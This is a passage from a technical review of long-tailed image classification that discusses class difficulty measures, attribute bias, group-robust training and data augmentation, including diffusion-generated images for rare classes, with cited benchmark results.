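where $A_c$ is its accuracy on that set. If two classes have accuracies of 90% and 50%, the harder one gets five times the weight at $\tau=1$ and 25 times at $\tau=2$. The exponent rises automatically when the gap between the best and worst classes widens. This avoids a weakness of focal loss, which weights single images by difficulty. A larger share of tail-class images is hard, but head classes still contain more hard images in total, so focal loss can end up favouring them. The cost is a held-out balanced set, which for the rarest classes may need more labelled images than the training set has.

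Accuracy on held-out images identifies a difficult class without explaining the difficulty. Ma, Jiao and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Semantic Scale Imbalance*, tried to predict it from the variety of a class's features. For a class with $m$ images and $d$-dimensional features, they put the features in the columns of a matrix $Z$, subtract the mean $\bar{Z}$, and compute

$$S' = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\det\left(I + \frac{d}{m}(Z-\bar{Z})(Z-\bar{Z})^\top\right)$$

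This is roughly the logarithm of the volume that the features occupy, so it is large when they vary in many directions. Ma and colleagues then multiply it by a factor that is smaller for classes whose centres lie close to those of other classes. The table gives each measure's correlation with per-class accuracy for an 18-layer network.

| Measure | CIFAR-10-LT | CIFAR-10 (balanced) |
|---|---|---|
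| Number of images | 0.83 | – |
| Effective number of images | 0.87 | – |
| Distance from other classes | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Feature volume | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Feature volume and distance combined | 0.96 | 0.79 |

The combined measure does best, but each correlation is computed from only ten classes. With so few classes, a correlation of 0.54 is statistically compatible with no relation. The combined measure also has a smoothing constant. Ma and colleagues compared five values of it on these same correlations, and the table shows the best result.

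Classes with less feature variety did worse, although the variance calculation implies that more varied classes are harder. Both can be true because the spread $\sigma_y$ describes all possible images of a class, while feature volume describes only what the network extracted from the class's training images. A class that varies widely but whose training images happen to look alike would be hard to learn and still have a small feature volume.

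Eser, Akbaş and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance*, reach a conclusion closer to the variance calculation. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the images of a class vary. Under their theoretical assumptions, the number of images needed to bring a class's error below $\epsilon$ grows at least like $(1/\epsilon)^{d}$, where $d$ is the class's intrinsic dimension. Halving the error would then take 8 times as many images for a three-dimensional class and 1,024 times as many for a ten-dimensional one.

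They estimate the dimension from the training images without training a network, then set loss weights or sampling probabilities in proportion to it. The theorem supports only the direction of the correction, since the weights grow linearly with dimension and not exponentially. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, their two-stage reweighting reached 76.4% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for ordinary training and 74.7% for weights based on class size. On CIFAR-100-LT, the corresponding accuracies were 41.7%, 38.9% and 41.1%.

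Two further experiments test whether dimension itself matters. When Eser and colleagues shuffled the dimension values among classes, accuracy fell to 71.5% and 38.8%, about the level of ordinary training. They also built a balanced dataset from ten CIFAR-10 classes and ten classes of house-number digits. The digits had clearly lower dimensions, but methods based on class size could not distinguish any of the classes because all were equal in size. With 100 images per class, sampling by dimension raised accuracy from 66.4% to 67.3%, but results varied by about that much between runs. Dimension estimates also become unreliable for very small classes, which are the ones that long-tailed methods most need to measure.

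### Attribute bias

All these measures give one number to a whole class, but some images within a class are much harder to classify than others, often because their attributes are rare. Attributes include properties of the object, such as colour and posture, and of the picture, such as lighting and background.

Rare attributes cause an error that collecting more images in the same proportions does not correct. Suppose a feature has the value +1 for white doves and −1 for brown ones, and 90% of the training doves are white. The training mean is then 0.8. If half the doves in the test set are brown, the test mean is 0. Collecting ten times as many training doves, still 90% white, would make the estimate of 0.8 more precise but would not move it towards 0.

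Tang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification*, express this problem in a formula. They describe an image by two sets of variables. The class-specific parts $z_c$, such as feathers or wheels, mean the same thing in every dataset. The attributes $z_a$ vary among images of a class. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(y \mid z_c, z_a) = \underbrace{\frac{P(z_c \mid y)}{P(z_c)}}_{\text{class evidence}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(z_a \mid y, z_c)}{P(z_a \mid z_c)}}_{\text{attribute bias}} \times \underbrace{P(y)}_{\text{class bias}}$$

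The last factor is the label prior, which logit adjustment removes. The middle factor compares how common an attribute is in class $y$ with how common it is among all images that have the same class-specific parts. This comparison leads to two kinds of error.

One effect of uneven variation is low confidence on unusual members of a class. Suppose that 20% of the training images with feathers show doves. White feathers appear in 60% of the dove images and 30% of all the feathered images, so they raise the probability of "dove" from 20% to 40%. Brown feathers appear in 5% of the dove images and 20% of all the feathered images, so they lower the probability from 20% to 5%. A brown dove therefore gets one eighth of the "dove" probability that a white dove gets.

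The second error comes from a spurious correlation. If fields appear in 80% of tractor images but only 10% of all images of wheeled vehicles, the presence of a field multiplies the probability of "tractor" by eight. A harvester photographed in a field has wheels and a background typical of tractors, so the network may classify it as a tractor. When the harvester is also a tail class, the label prior further biases the prediction toward "tractor".

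If the class-specific parts identified the class with certainty, the attributes would add no information and the middle factor in the formula would equal 1. Attribute bias matters only when the evidence the network has extracted leaves some doubt about the class, for instance because the network has learned to detect wheels but not the parts peculiar to a harvester. Better features would therefore reduce the bias even if the attributes in the training data stayed just as uneven. Tang and colleagues try to improve the features because most datasets have no attribute labels, and there are too many possible combinations of attributes to balance.

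### Testing on balanced attributes

Standard long-tailed benchmarks balance only class sizes, so they cannot measure this bias. Tang and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-GLT (generalized long-tailed classification). It has 1,000 classes, two training sets of about 114,000 images each and two test sets of 60,000 images each. The benchmark pairs these training and test sets to form three protocols.

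| Protocol | Training images per class | Attributes in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise long tail | 4 to 570 | Same proportions as in training |
| Attribute-wise long tail | 114 | Balanced |
| Generalized long tail | 4 to 570 | Balanced |

The classes are balanced in both test sets.

ImageNet has no attribute labels, so the benchmark uses clusters instead. Tang and colleagues computed features for every image with a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, then divided each class into six clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. They set the two largest clusters of each class to hold 70% of its images, the middle two 20% and the smallest two 10%. The balanced test set takes ten images from each cluster. In the attribute-wise protocol, a common cluster has about 40 training images and a rare one about six.

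The example clusters differ in material or background, but a cluster can also be a subtype of the object or a collection of odd pictures. A small cluster may be hard to classify because its images are confusing as well as rare. A training set balanced across clusters would help separate these causes, but the benchmark does not include one.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent under the attribute-wise protocol, where every class has 114 training images.

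| Method | Common clusters | Middle clusters | Rare clusters | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.0 | 40.1 | 28.1 | 41.7 |
| Classifier retraining | 57.5 | 39.7 | 27.6 | 41.6 |
| Balanced Softmax | 56.5 | 39.8 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| LDAM | 59.0 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 42.7 |
| BBN | 60.9 | 41.1 | 27.8 | 43.3 |
| RandAugment | 62.4 | 45.0 | 31.5 | 46.3 |
| RIDE | 63.5 | 45.6 | 32.6 | 47.2 |
| Invariant feature learning | 61.4 | 44.8 | 31.5 | 45.9 |

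Even with equal class sizes, ordinary training was twice as accurate on common clusters as on rare ones. Most class-rebalancing methods left the overall score almost unchanged, and for some this follows from their definition. Balanced Softmax, for example, is identical to cross-entropy when classes are the same size, so its 0.4-point difference from ordinary training is probably variation between runs. LDAM and BBN gained a little more, but they also change the margins, the network design or the learning-rate schedule, and neither improved accuracy on rare clusters.

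Random image changes (RandAugment) and a network with several classifiers (RIDE) did much better, but they did not close the accuracy gap between common and rare appearances. The gap was 29 points with ordinary training, 31 with either RandAugment or RIDE, and 30 with invariant feature learning. These methods raised accuracy on common and rare appearances by similar amounts, so they seem to improve the features in general more than they correct for rarity.

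Balancing the attributes in the test set also lowers the scores of networks trained on long-tailed classes. The same ordinary network scored 42.5% when the test attributes had the training proportions and 34.8% when they were balanced. With logit adjustment, the scores were 46.5% and 37.8%, so correcting for class size did not reduce this drop.

Tang and colleagues also measured precision, the share of images assigned to a class that belong to it, averaged over classes. Under the generalized protocol, logit adjustment raised accuracy on Few classes from 10.3% to 24.1% but lowered their precision from 49.1% to 28.6%. The classifier found more of the tail-class images by assigning more images to tail classes, many of them wrongly. Invariant feature learning raised overall accuracy from 34.8% to 38.0% and overall precision from 40.7% to 44.5%.

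### Invariant feature learning

The method tries to make a class's features similar whether its attributes are common or rare. Since attribute labels are missing, it uses the network's own confidence as a substitute:

1. Train the network with cross-entropy for 60 epochs.
2. Record the predicted probability of the correct class for every training image. Within a class, treat low-probability images as those with rare attributes.
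3. Create two versions of the training data, called environments. The first samples images uniformly within each class. The second repeats the least confident 20% of a class until they make up 80% of it.
4. Compute one centre per class, a moving average of its features over both environments.
5. Continue training on both environments with the loss below, and rebuild the environments every 20 epochs.

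$$-\log p_y + \alpha\left\lVert \Phi(x) - C_y \right\rVert$$

Here $C_y$ is the centre of the correct class and $\alpha$ is a small weight, at most 0.005. The second term pulls the features of all images of a class towards the same point.

With only the first environment, the method is the same as the older, ordinary centre loss, and accuracy under the attribute-wise protocol fell from 41.7% to 40.0%. Using two environments raised it to 45.9%, and adding a third made almost no difference (46.0%). The position of the centre may explain why the second environment helped. In a class with 80 white doves at +1 and 20 brown doves at −1, the centre in the first environment lies at 0.6, close to the white doves, so the loss rewards features that describe whiteness. The second environment reverses the proportions, so its mean is −0.6 and the shared centre is at 0. A feature that encodes colour then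 moves both kinds of dove away from the centre.

Part of the gain may come from repeating the difficult images, independently of the centre loss. The ablation does not include a network trained on both environments with cross-entropy alone, which would have measured this effect. Focal loss, which also emphasises low-confidence images, lowered accuracy to 39.6%, so that form of extra weighting is not enough by itself. Invariant risk minimisation is an earlier method for learning features on which the same classifier works best in every environment. It reached 44.5% with the same two environments, but training broke down in two of five runs.

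Confidence is also an imperfect sign of rarity. Tang and colleagues showed that images with lower confidence scores lie further from their class centre, but the same is likely to be true of any image that is hard to classify, including one that is mislabelled or ambiguous. The approach assumes that the dataset contains no mislabelled or ambiguous images.

On ImageNet-GLT, adding the method raised RandAugment from 46.3% to 52.1% and RIDE from 47.2% to 52.4%. The results were weaker on MSCOCO-GLT, a second benchmark with 29 classes and 196 human-labelled attributes. With equal class sizes, the method raised ordinary training there from 50.2% to 52.9%, below LDAM's 55.5%, and left RIDE unchanged at 58.9%. The human labels make this a more direct test of attributes than the clusters, but the test set is only approximately balanced because an object can have several attributes.

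A single centre poorly describes a class with several distinct forms. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Tailed Classification Based on Coarse-Grained Leading Forest and Multi-center Loss*, give the example of garages, whose photos may show the outside, the inside with a car, or the inside without one. Their method groups each class into trees of similar images and gives every tree its own centre. It builds the second environment by sampling evenly across classes and across branches of the trees, so it doesn't depend on confidence. Under the generalized protocol it reached 38.0%, compared with 37.2% for their rerun of Tang and colleagues' method and 34.3% for ordinary training. Adding logit adjustment lowered the score to 34.5%, and accuracy fell sharply on Many classes. The second environment had already balanced the classes, so this looks like another case of correcting twice for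 class size.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Long-Tailed Problem via Intra- and Inter-Category Balance*, give difficult images within each class more weight without using centres. They sort the images of each class by the size of their loss gradient and give more weight to those in sparsely filled parts of the range. Sorting each class separately prevents the easy images of head classes from dominating. They also use a margin based on class size. On a version of ImageNet with an imbalance factor of 100, accuracy rose from 36.7% to 38.8%, compared with 38.0% for the best earlier loss in their comparison.

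### Hidden subgroups in medical images

Rare appearances matter especially in medicine, where one label can cover conditions with different risks. A "lung cancer" label, for example, includes solid and subsolid tumours, in the centre of the lung or near its edge. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner et al., 2019) describes this problem, called hidden stratification, and reports differences in performance of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

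An overall score can hide a difference in accuracy between common and rare subtypes. If a program detects 95% of common tumours and 75% of a rare subtype that makes up one case in ten, it detects 93% of tumours overall. The consequences are worse when the rare subtype is also more dangerous.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for these subgroups in three ways. In schema completion, experts add finer labels to the test images. In error auditing, a person looks for patterns among the mistakes. Algorithmic measurement uses clustering to find groups with unusually many errors. Clustering needs the least labour, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training encourages a network to discard differences that are irrelevant to its labels, such as subtle effects of how a scanner acquired an image. Clusters of the network's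 features may then fail to separate the affected images. The paper adds that clinical records do not list such signal-level differences either, so dividing the test images by age, sex or hospital will also miss them. The objection to clustering also applies to ImageNet-GLT, whose clusters come from the features of a trained classifier.

### Training for the worst group

When the groups are known, training can target the one with the highest loss. Consider a program that separates waterbirds from landbirds. Each kind can appear against water or land, which gives four groups, and waterbirds on land are rare. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises

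$$\max_{g} L_g$$

where $L_g$ is the mean training loss of group $g$. If the four losses are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, only a reduction in the last one lowers the objective. Training works on that group until another becomes the worst. A class-balanced loss would instead average over all waterbirds, most of them on water.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that the plain version of this method fails in overparameterised networks. Such a network can fit every training image, so the loss of every group, including the highest, approaches zero. The network still does badly on new images from the rare group, but the training loss no longer reflects this. The effect of loss weights fades for much the same reason.

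Using a much stronger L2 penalty than usual, or stopping training early, prevents the network from fitting the rare group perfectly. With either change, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and one language task, while average accuracy stayed high. The strong penalty is therefore part of the method and needs tuning.

The vector-scaling loss needs no such penalty in the linear model of Behnia and colleagues. They apply it to groups instead of classes and give each group a multiplicative factor close to its share of the training data. Their bound on the worst-group error approaches zero as the model grows, for any degree of imbalance, if the true class features are at least as strong as the spurious ones and the model is large enough relative to the number of images.

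Both methods need a group label for every training image, but not for test images. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a study of medical imaging, describes identifying the groups as the missing step, because the metadata available to developers often do not match the clinically relevant failures. Some methods need fewer group labels. JTT (Just Train Twice) trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images the first got wrong. DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains only the last layer on data balanced across groups, much as classifier retraining uses data balanced across classes.

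### Rare combinations of attributes

Large pretrained models can now supply approximate attribute labels. In *Compositional Attribute Imbalance in Vision Datasets*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to label each image with one value for each of 20 attributes, such as colour, material and shape, from more than 300 possible values.

Across 12 datasets, images with common attributes generally had higher and more stable accuracy, but a single rare attribute did not reliably lower it. Chen and colleagues suggest that an image with a rare colour may still have a common shape and background. They therefore ranked the values of each attribute from most to least common and added up each image's 20 ranks. Accuracy fell gradually as this total rose.

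The pattern is consistent with Tang and colleagues' argument that the combinations matter, but it does not show that rarity causes the errors. CLIP must choose a value for all 20 attributes, even those that do not apply, and a blurred or unusual image may get both strange labels and a wrong classification.

To give rare combinations more influence, Chen and colleagues sample each image in proportion to its score raised to the power 1.2, and then apply methods that mix parts of two images. The correction is mild, since an ImageNet image one standard deviation above the mean score is drawn only about twice as often as one the same distance below.

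### Transferring attention from head classes

Resampling a tail class's few images cannot supply combinations missing from them. Wan and colleagues instead use head classes to guide which parts of an image the network focuses on.

They extended their comparison, described earlier, of attention maps from networks trained on long-tailed and balanced data. For each tail image, they computed a second map from the long-tailed network, for the head class it scored highest. Although that class was wrong, this map matched the balanced network's map for the correct class better than the first map did. Training on a head class with varied backgrounds had apparently led the network to focus on objects.

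Shortcut-resistant CAM distillation, a training method that uses class activation maps (CAMs), adds a penalty late in training for images from classes with fewer than 100 images. For each such image, it averages the maps of several likely head classes, giving more weight to maps that are smooth and concentrated in a small area. It then penalises the squared difference between this average and the map for the correct class. The penalty is multiplied by $100/n_y$, where $n_y$ is the number of images in the class, so its weight is 20 times as large for a class with five images as for one with 100.

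On ImageNet-LT, adding the method to BCL, a contrastive method, raised accuracy on Few classes from 36.3% to 39.6% and overall accuracy from 55.7% to 57.0%. Adding it to GLMC raised accuracy on Few classes from 30.4% to 34.2% but lowered accuracy on Medium classes by 0.3 points. On CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, it lowered BCL's overall accuracy by 0.6 points. A fixed mask over the middle of the picture worked less well than the head-class maps, so the gain is not just due to objects usually being in the centre.

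These test sets have the same backgrounds as the training data, so the gains do not measure how well the network would recognise a speedboat on a trailer. ImageNet-GLT would test this more directly. The method also depends on the head class being free of the shortcut. For a harvester in a field, the most likely head class is the tractor, and if the network recognises tractors partly by the field, the borrowed map will direct attention to the field too.

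## Augmentation and generated images for rare classes

Resampling, new losses and borrowed attention maps all rely on the images a tail class already has. Data augmentation adds altered or artificial training images to supply some of the missing variety. The methods range from randomly altering single images to generating entirely new ones, and all of them risk producing images that don't match their labels.

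### Random changes and blended images

RandAugment applies random changes, such as rotations and colour shifts, to each image, and has only two settings to tune, the number of changes and their strength. It adds no variety beyond its fixed list of changes, so a goose photographed on grass still appears on grass.

Stronger augmentation is not always better for rare classes. In their review, Zhang and colleagues describe CUDA, a 2023 method that sets the amount of augmentation separately for each class. Its developers found that strong augmentation suits head classes better than tail classes. Zhou and colleagues took the opposite approach, using their generator to alter only images from small classes.

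Mixup blends two whole images and their labels:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_a + (1-\lambda)x_b, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_a + (1-\lambda)y_b$$

Here $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. CutMix instead replaces a rectangle in one image with the same region of another, and weights the two images' labels by area. If both images come from ordinary sampling, most of the new variety goes to head classes. In CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, the Many classes hold 81% of the images, so about two thirds of pairs contain only images from those classes.

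Remix blends images as Mixup does but gives the rarer class a larger share of the label. *TopoMix* (2026) argues that natural images do not lie along straight lines between one another, so uniform blending may work poorly for scarce tail images. It instead uses a mask that varies smoothly across the image.

### Pasting rare objects onto common backgrounds

Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *The Majority Can Help the Minority*, adapted CutMix to long-tailed data. Their method, context-rich minority oversampling (CMO), creates each training image in four steps:

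1. Draw a background image in the ordinary way, so that it usually comes from a head class.
2. Draw a foreground image from class $k$ with probability proportional to $1/n_k$, so that it usually comes from a tail class.
3. Cut a random rectangle from the foreground image and paste it onto the background.
4. Divide the label between the two classes according to the area each image covers.

In CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, this rule takes about three quarters of the pasted rectangles from Few classes. A snow goose that always stands on grass in the training data can now appear against sea or sky. But the rectangle does not follow the object's outline, so it may contain only grass, or it may cover the head-class object that the label still includes.

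The table gives accuracy in per cent with cross-entropy.

| Dataset and method | Many | Medium | Few | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, ordinary training | 65.3 | 37.6 | 8.7 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, CutMix | 71.0 | 37.9 | 4.9 | about 39.6 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, CMO | 70.4 | 42.5 | 14.4 | 43.9 |
| ImageNet-LT, ordinary training | 64.0 | 33.8 | 5.8 | 41.6 |
| ImageNet-LT, CutMix | 68.6 | 38.1 | 8.1 | 45.5 |
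| ImageNet-LT, CMO | 67.0 | 42.3 | 20.5 | 49.1 |

On CIFAR-100-LT, CutMix helped on average but nearly halved accuracy on Few classes. (Park and colleagues list its overall accuracy as 35.6%, but their group scores imply 39.6%.) CMO differs from CutMix only in how it chooses the foreground image, and it avoided the loss on Few classes.

Accuracy also depends on where the background image comes from. When Park and colleagues drew both images mainly from tail classes, accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT was 37.9%, lower than with ordinary training. Replacing CutMix with Mixup while keeping CMO's sampling gave slightly higher accuracy on Few classes (15.9%) but only 54.8% on Many classes.

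CMO adds less to methods that already correct for class size. On ImageNet-LT, it raised the overall accuracy of Balanced Softmax from 51.0% to 52.3% and its accuracy on Few classes from 32.1% to 36.7%. When the models were trained for 400 epochs with RandAugment, CMO raised the accuracy of Balanced Softmax from 33.0% to 44.2% on Few classes and from 66.7% to 67.0% on Many classes. Without CMO, longer training and RandAugment had therefore mainly helped the Many classes.

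On iNaturalist 2018, adding CMO to RIDE, a network with several classifiers, raised overall accuracy from 72.2% to 72.8% but lowered accuracy on the head classes (the "Many" group) from 70.2% to 68.7%. Random backgrounds can also be unsuitable for some kinds of image. *Long-tailed Food Classification* (2022) reports that mixing a food image with a very different one can destroy what identifies the dish, so it chooses visually similar head-class images instead, which presumably gives up some variety.

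### Moving the spread of head-class features onto tail classes

Other methods add variety to the features instead of the pixels. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Representation Learning on Long-tailed Data*, surround each tail-class feature vector with a "feature cloud" of possible variations. They measure variation by the angle between a feature vector and the centre of its class:

1. Keep a moving average of each class's features as its centre.
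2. Store the angles between recent training features and that centre, and compute their variance.
3. Average the variances of all head classes to get $\sigma_h^2$.
4. For each training image of a tail class with variance $\sigma_t^2$, draw a random angle $\alpha$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_h^2-\sigma_t^2$.
5. Add $\alpha$ to the angles between the image's features and the weight vectors when computing the loss.

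For a tail image, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(\cos(\theta_y+\alpha)-m)}}{e^{s(\cos(\theta_y+\alpha)-m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos(\theta_j+\alpha)}}$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the features and the weight vector of class $j$, $s$ is a fixed scale and $m$ is a margin. Suppose the angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees in head classes and 6 degrees in a tail class. The variances are 100 and 36, so the added angle has a variance of 64, or a standard deviation of 8 degrees. If the two sources of variation are independent, the tail class now varies as much as a head class.

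Liu and colleagues tested the method on face recognition and on matching photographs of pedestrians, where each person is a class. In one pedestrian experiment with four images per tail class, the angular variance averaged 0.463 in head classes and 0.288 in tail classes. Training with the feature clouds made the real tail features more compact, reducing their variance to 0.201, probably because the network had to classify them correctly even after random shifts.

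The method assumes that every tail class would vary as much as the average head class if it had enough images. This is plausible for images of people, which all vary in pose, lighting and camera angle, but less so for a dataset that contains both road signs and dogs. *Geometric Prior Guided Feature Representation Learning for Long-Tailed Classification* (2024) makes a narrower assumption and borrows the shape of the feature distribution only from the most similar head class.

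MetaSAug (2021) learns directions in feature space that change an image's appearance but not its class. A class with five images shows at most four directions of variation, too few for a direct estimate in a feature space with hundreds of dimensions. MetaSAug therefore learns the directions by checking their effect on a separate balanced set. Park and colleagues object that this set contains more images of the tail classes than the training data does.

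*Confusion-Aware Spectral Regularizer for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on a small vision transformer trained from scratch. The table shows the results on ImageNet-LT.

| Method | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.7 | 43.9 | 16.3 | 46.5 |
| Remix | 69.5 | 46.9 | 25.7 | 50.1 |
| MetaSAug | 66.6 | 47.9 | 30.6 | 51.9 |
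| CMO | 67.4 | 50.2 | 29.0 | 52.2 |
| Balanced Meta-Softmax | 69.8 | 53.1 | 30.2 | 54.6 |

Balanced Meta-Softmax, which combines Balanced Softmax with a learned sampling rate, matched the augmentation methods on tail classes without losing accuracy on head classes. But small differences in this comparison are unreliable. The overall accuracy reported for Balanced Meta-Softmax on iNaturalist is higher than all three of its group scores, which is impossible.

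### Training a diffusion model on the long-tailed data

A diffusion model learns to generate images by removing noise. During training, it receives a real image $x_0$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ rises, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls towards zero and noise replaces the image. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from the noisy image, the value of $t$ and the class label. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. *Latent-based Diffusion Model for Long-tailed Recognition* (2024) uses the same process to generate feature vectors.

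In *DiffuLT*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on the long-tailed dataset alone and used it to bring smaller classes up to a fixed size. On CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, they added 39,153 generated images to the 10,847 real ones. Images from a standard diffusion model raised accuracy from 38.3% to 43.8%, and images from an existing variant, the class-balancing diffusion model (CBDM), raised it to 46.6%. CBDM penalises differences between the noise predictions for different class labels, so what it learns from head classes can help it generate images of tail classes.

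Shao and colleagues sorted CBDM's generated images by their distance in feature space from the centre of the real images to find out which ones helped. They expressed this distance as a multiple of the largest distance between two real images of the class.

| Generated images added | Number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 38.3 |
| Up to 1 unit from the centre | 21,511 | 44.2 |
| 1 to 2 units | 11,886 | 45.2 |
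| More than 2 units | 5,756 | 36.2 |
| All | 39,153 | 46.6 |

The most distant images lowered accuracy, and the examples shown from this group typically have visible defects. The closest images helped less than the middle group even though there were almost twice as many of them, which suggests that near-copies of real images add little. Shao and colleagues therefore trained the generator with a target distance of 1.5 units, which raised accuracy to 49.7%. Discarding the most distant images raised it to 50.3%, and giving the remaining generated images 0.3 times the weight of real ones raised it to 51.5%.

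Most of the gain came from the smaller classes. Accuracy rose from 65.2% to 69.0% on Many classes, from 37.1% to 51.6% on Medium and from 9.1% to 29.7% on Few. On ImageNet-LT with a ResNet-50, accuracy on Few classes rose from 5.8% to 39.4%, but accuracy on Many classes fell from 64.0% to 63.3%.

Part of the improvement may come from longer training. With the same number of epochs, the enlarged CIFAR set gives about 4.6 times as many training steps as the original. The most distant images were harmful, so extra steps alone are not enough, but a baseline with the same number of steps would have been a better control. The whole procedure also takes about four times as long as ordinary training.

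An earlier version of DiffuLT filtered its generated images with a classifier trained on the original data. The best rule removed an image only if the classifier gave the image's intended class a probability below 0.0000005. This rule kept three quarters of the images and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 50.7%, while a threshold 100 times higher gave 49.0%. A classifier trained on long-tailed data tends to give tail classes low probabilities, so a strict filter may also discard good tail images.

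A generator trained on five images of a class has no direct evidence of how else that class can look. To test where the useful variation comes from, Shao and colleagues varied the number of head-class images in the generator's training data. In every case, they generated images only for classes with fewer than 100 real images. Accuracy on these classes was 25.0% without generated images, 26.0% when the generator trained only on these classes' own images, and 32.8% when it also trained on all the head-class images.

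The head-class images were therefore essential, although they may have helped partly by improving the generator's images in general. *X-ray Insights Unleashed* (2025) trains a diffusion model on normal chest X-rays, then uses it to paint over the common abnormalities in a patient's image with healthy tissue, leaving the rare ones untouched. The model never has to generate a rare abnormality, only healthy tissue, for which there are many training examples.

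### Generating images near the decision boundary

Borrowing from head classes can also blur the differences between classes. *Decision Boundary-aware Generation for Long-tailed Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the test features of different classes overlapped. Adding images from a diffusion model reduced the overlap, but encouraging the generator to transfer features from head to tail classes increased it again.

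The DBG method generates images close to the boundary between two classes. It adds noise to a real image, stopping halfway to pure noise, then takes further steps that use the generator's own predictions to weaken the features of the image's class. It then removes the noise with the generator conditioned on the label of another class that a classifier easily confuses with the original, and gives the new image that label.

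Such images can easily be mislabeled, so two filters check them. One removes images whose features lie too close to or too far from the average of the new class. The other removes images that a classifier confidently assigns to a third class. The table shows the effect of adding DBG's images to those of four other generators on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance factor of 100, with a 32-layer network.

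| Original generator | Tail, without DBG | Tail, with DBG | All, without DBG | All, with DBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBDM without its balancing loss | 25.9 | 26.7 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| CBDM | 28.6 | 30.1 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| OCLT | 25.7 | 27.4 | 49.3 | 50.3 |
| DiffuLT | 29.4 | 28.6 | 49.7 | 51.1 |

The gains are small, and adding DBG to DiffuLT lowered tail accuracy. With the first generator, changing the distance filter's limits could lower DBG's overall accuracy from 50.4% to as low as 49.3%. On CIFAR-10-LT, adding DBG to CBDM slightly lowered average accuracy across three imbalance factors.

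Without the filters, DBG's images lowered overall accuracy from 48.8% to 47.0% and tail accuracy from 25.9% to 23.2%. Terven and colleagues' artificial feature vectors near class boundaries had also harmed rare classes. Yang and colleagues found that, even with both filters, the generator's bias towards head classes limited the value of its images.

Transfer from head classes also helped, despite the overlap it causes. CBDM's balancing loss encourages this transfer, and the classifier was 2.0 points more accurate with the loss than without it. DiffuLT scored 49.7% here, compared with 51.5% in the original experiments. Yang and colleagues had to write their own version because no official code was available, which may explain the difference.

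### Generators trained on web images

A generator such as Stable Diffusion has already been trained on a huge collection of captioned web images, so it may be able to generate appearances of a class that are missing from the benchmark's training images. A user can prompt it with the class name and add details such as a setting or pose.

*Salient Concept-Aware Generative Data Augmentation* (2025) uses a language model to write the prompts. The method generates five images for every real one, and at least 250 per class in long-tailed experiments. The reported gain over earlier augmentation methods on long-tailed data is 6.5%, with the largest improvements on tail classes. The classifiers also start from CLIP, so both the generator and the classifier rely on outside knowledge.

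*Improving Diffusion-Based Augmentation for Data-Scarce Image Classification via Mask-Guided Reference Attention* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion to add images to long-tailed bird and flower datasets until every class is as large as the largest. Its guidance scale is 7, so the generator multiplies the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt by seven. Strong guidance makes images match the prompt more closely but usually makes them more alike. *SynBalance* addresses this trade-off by studying how the number, diversity and recognisability of generated images interact with their difference from real photographs. It then selects a subset of the generated images that complements the real data.

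Shao and colleagues argue that a pretrained generator leaks outside information into the benchmark and makes comparisons unfair. They also point out that suitable outside data may not exist for medical or military images. The first objection also applies to some simpler methods. AutoAugment, the predecessor of RandAugment, searches for the best image changes for a dataset, and the settings used for CIFAR-100-LT draw on balanced data from outside the benchmark. Shao and colleagues report that these settings raise baseline accuracy from 38.3% to 45.3%, and they exclude results that use them.

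In practice, there is no reason to avoid relevant outside data when it is available. Shao and colleagues expect a generator trained on more data to improve their results. A fair test of such a generator would also give competing methods outside data, such as real web images of each class. *Gen2Balance* (2026) notes that retrieved images add new knowledge but often have wrong labels, and that images of tail classes can be hard to find online. The same scarcity could limit a pretrained generator, because a prompt naming a rare species is useful only if the generator has learned what that species looks like.

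## Contrastive, self-supervised and multi-expert training

The methods in this section mostly change the training task, the number of classifiers or how the weights are updated, rather than adding variety to the training images as augmentation and image generation do.

### Pretraining without labels

Self-supervised learning trains a network on a task whose answers come from the images themselves. In rotation prediction, a program turns each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts the angle. The four angles are equally common however uneven the classes are, so the task doesn't teach the network a label prior. Class frequency still affects training indirectly, because most of the images show head classes.

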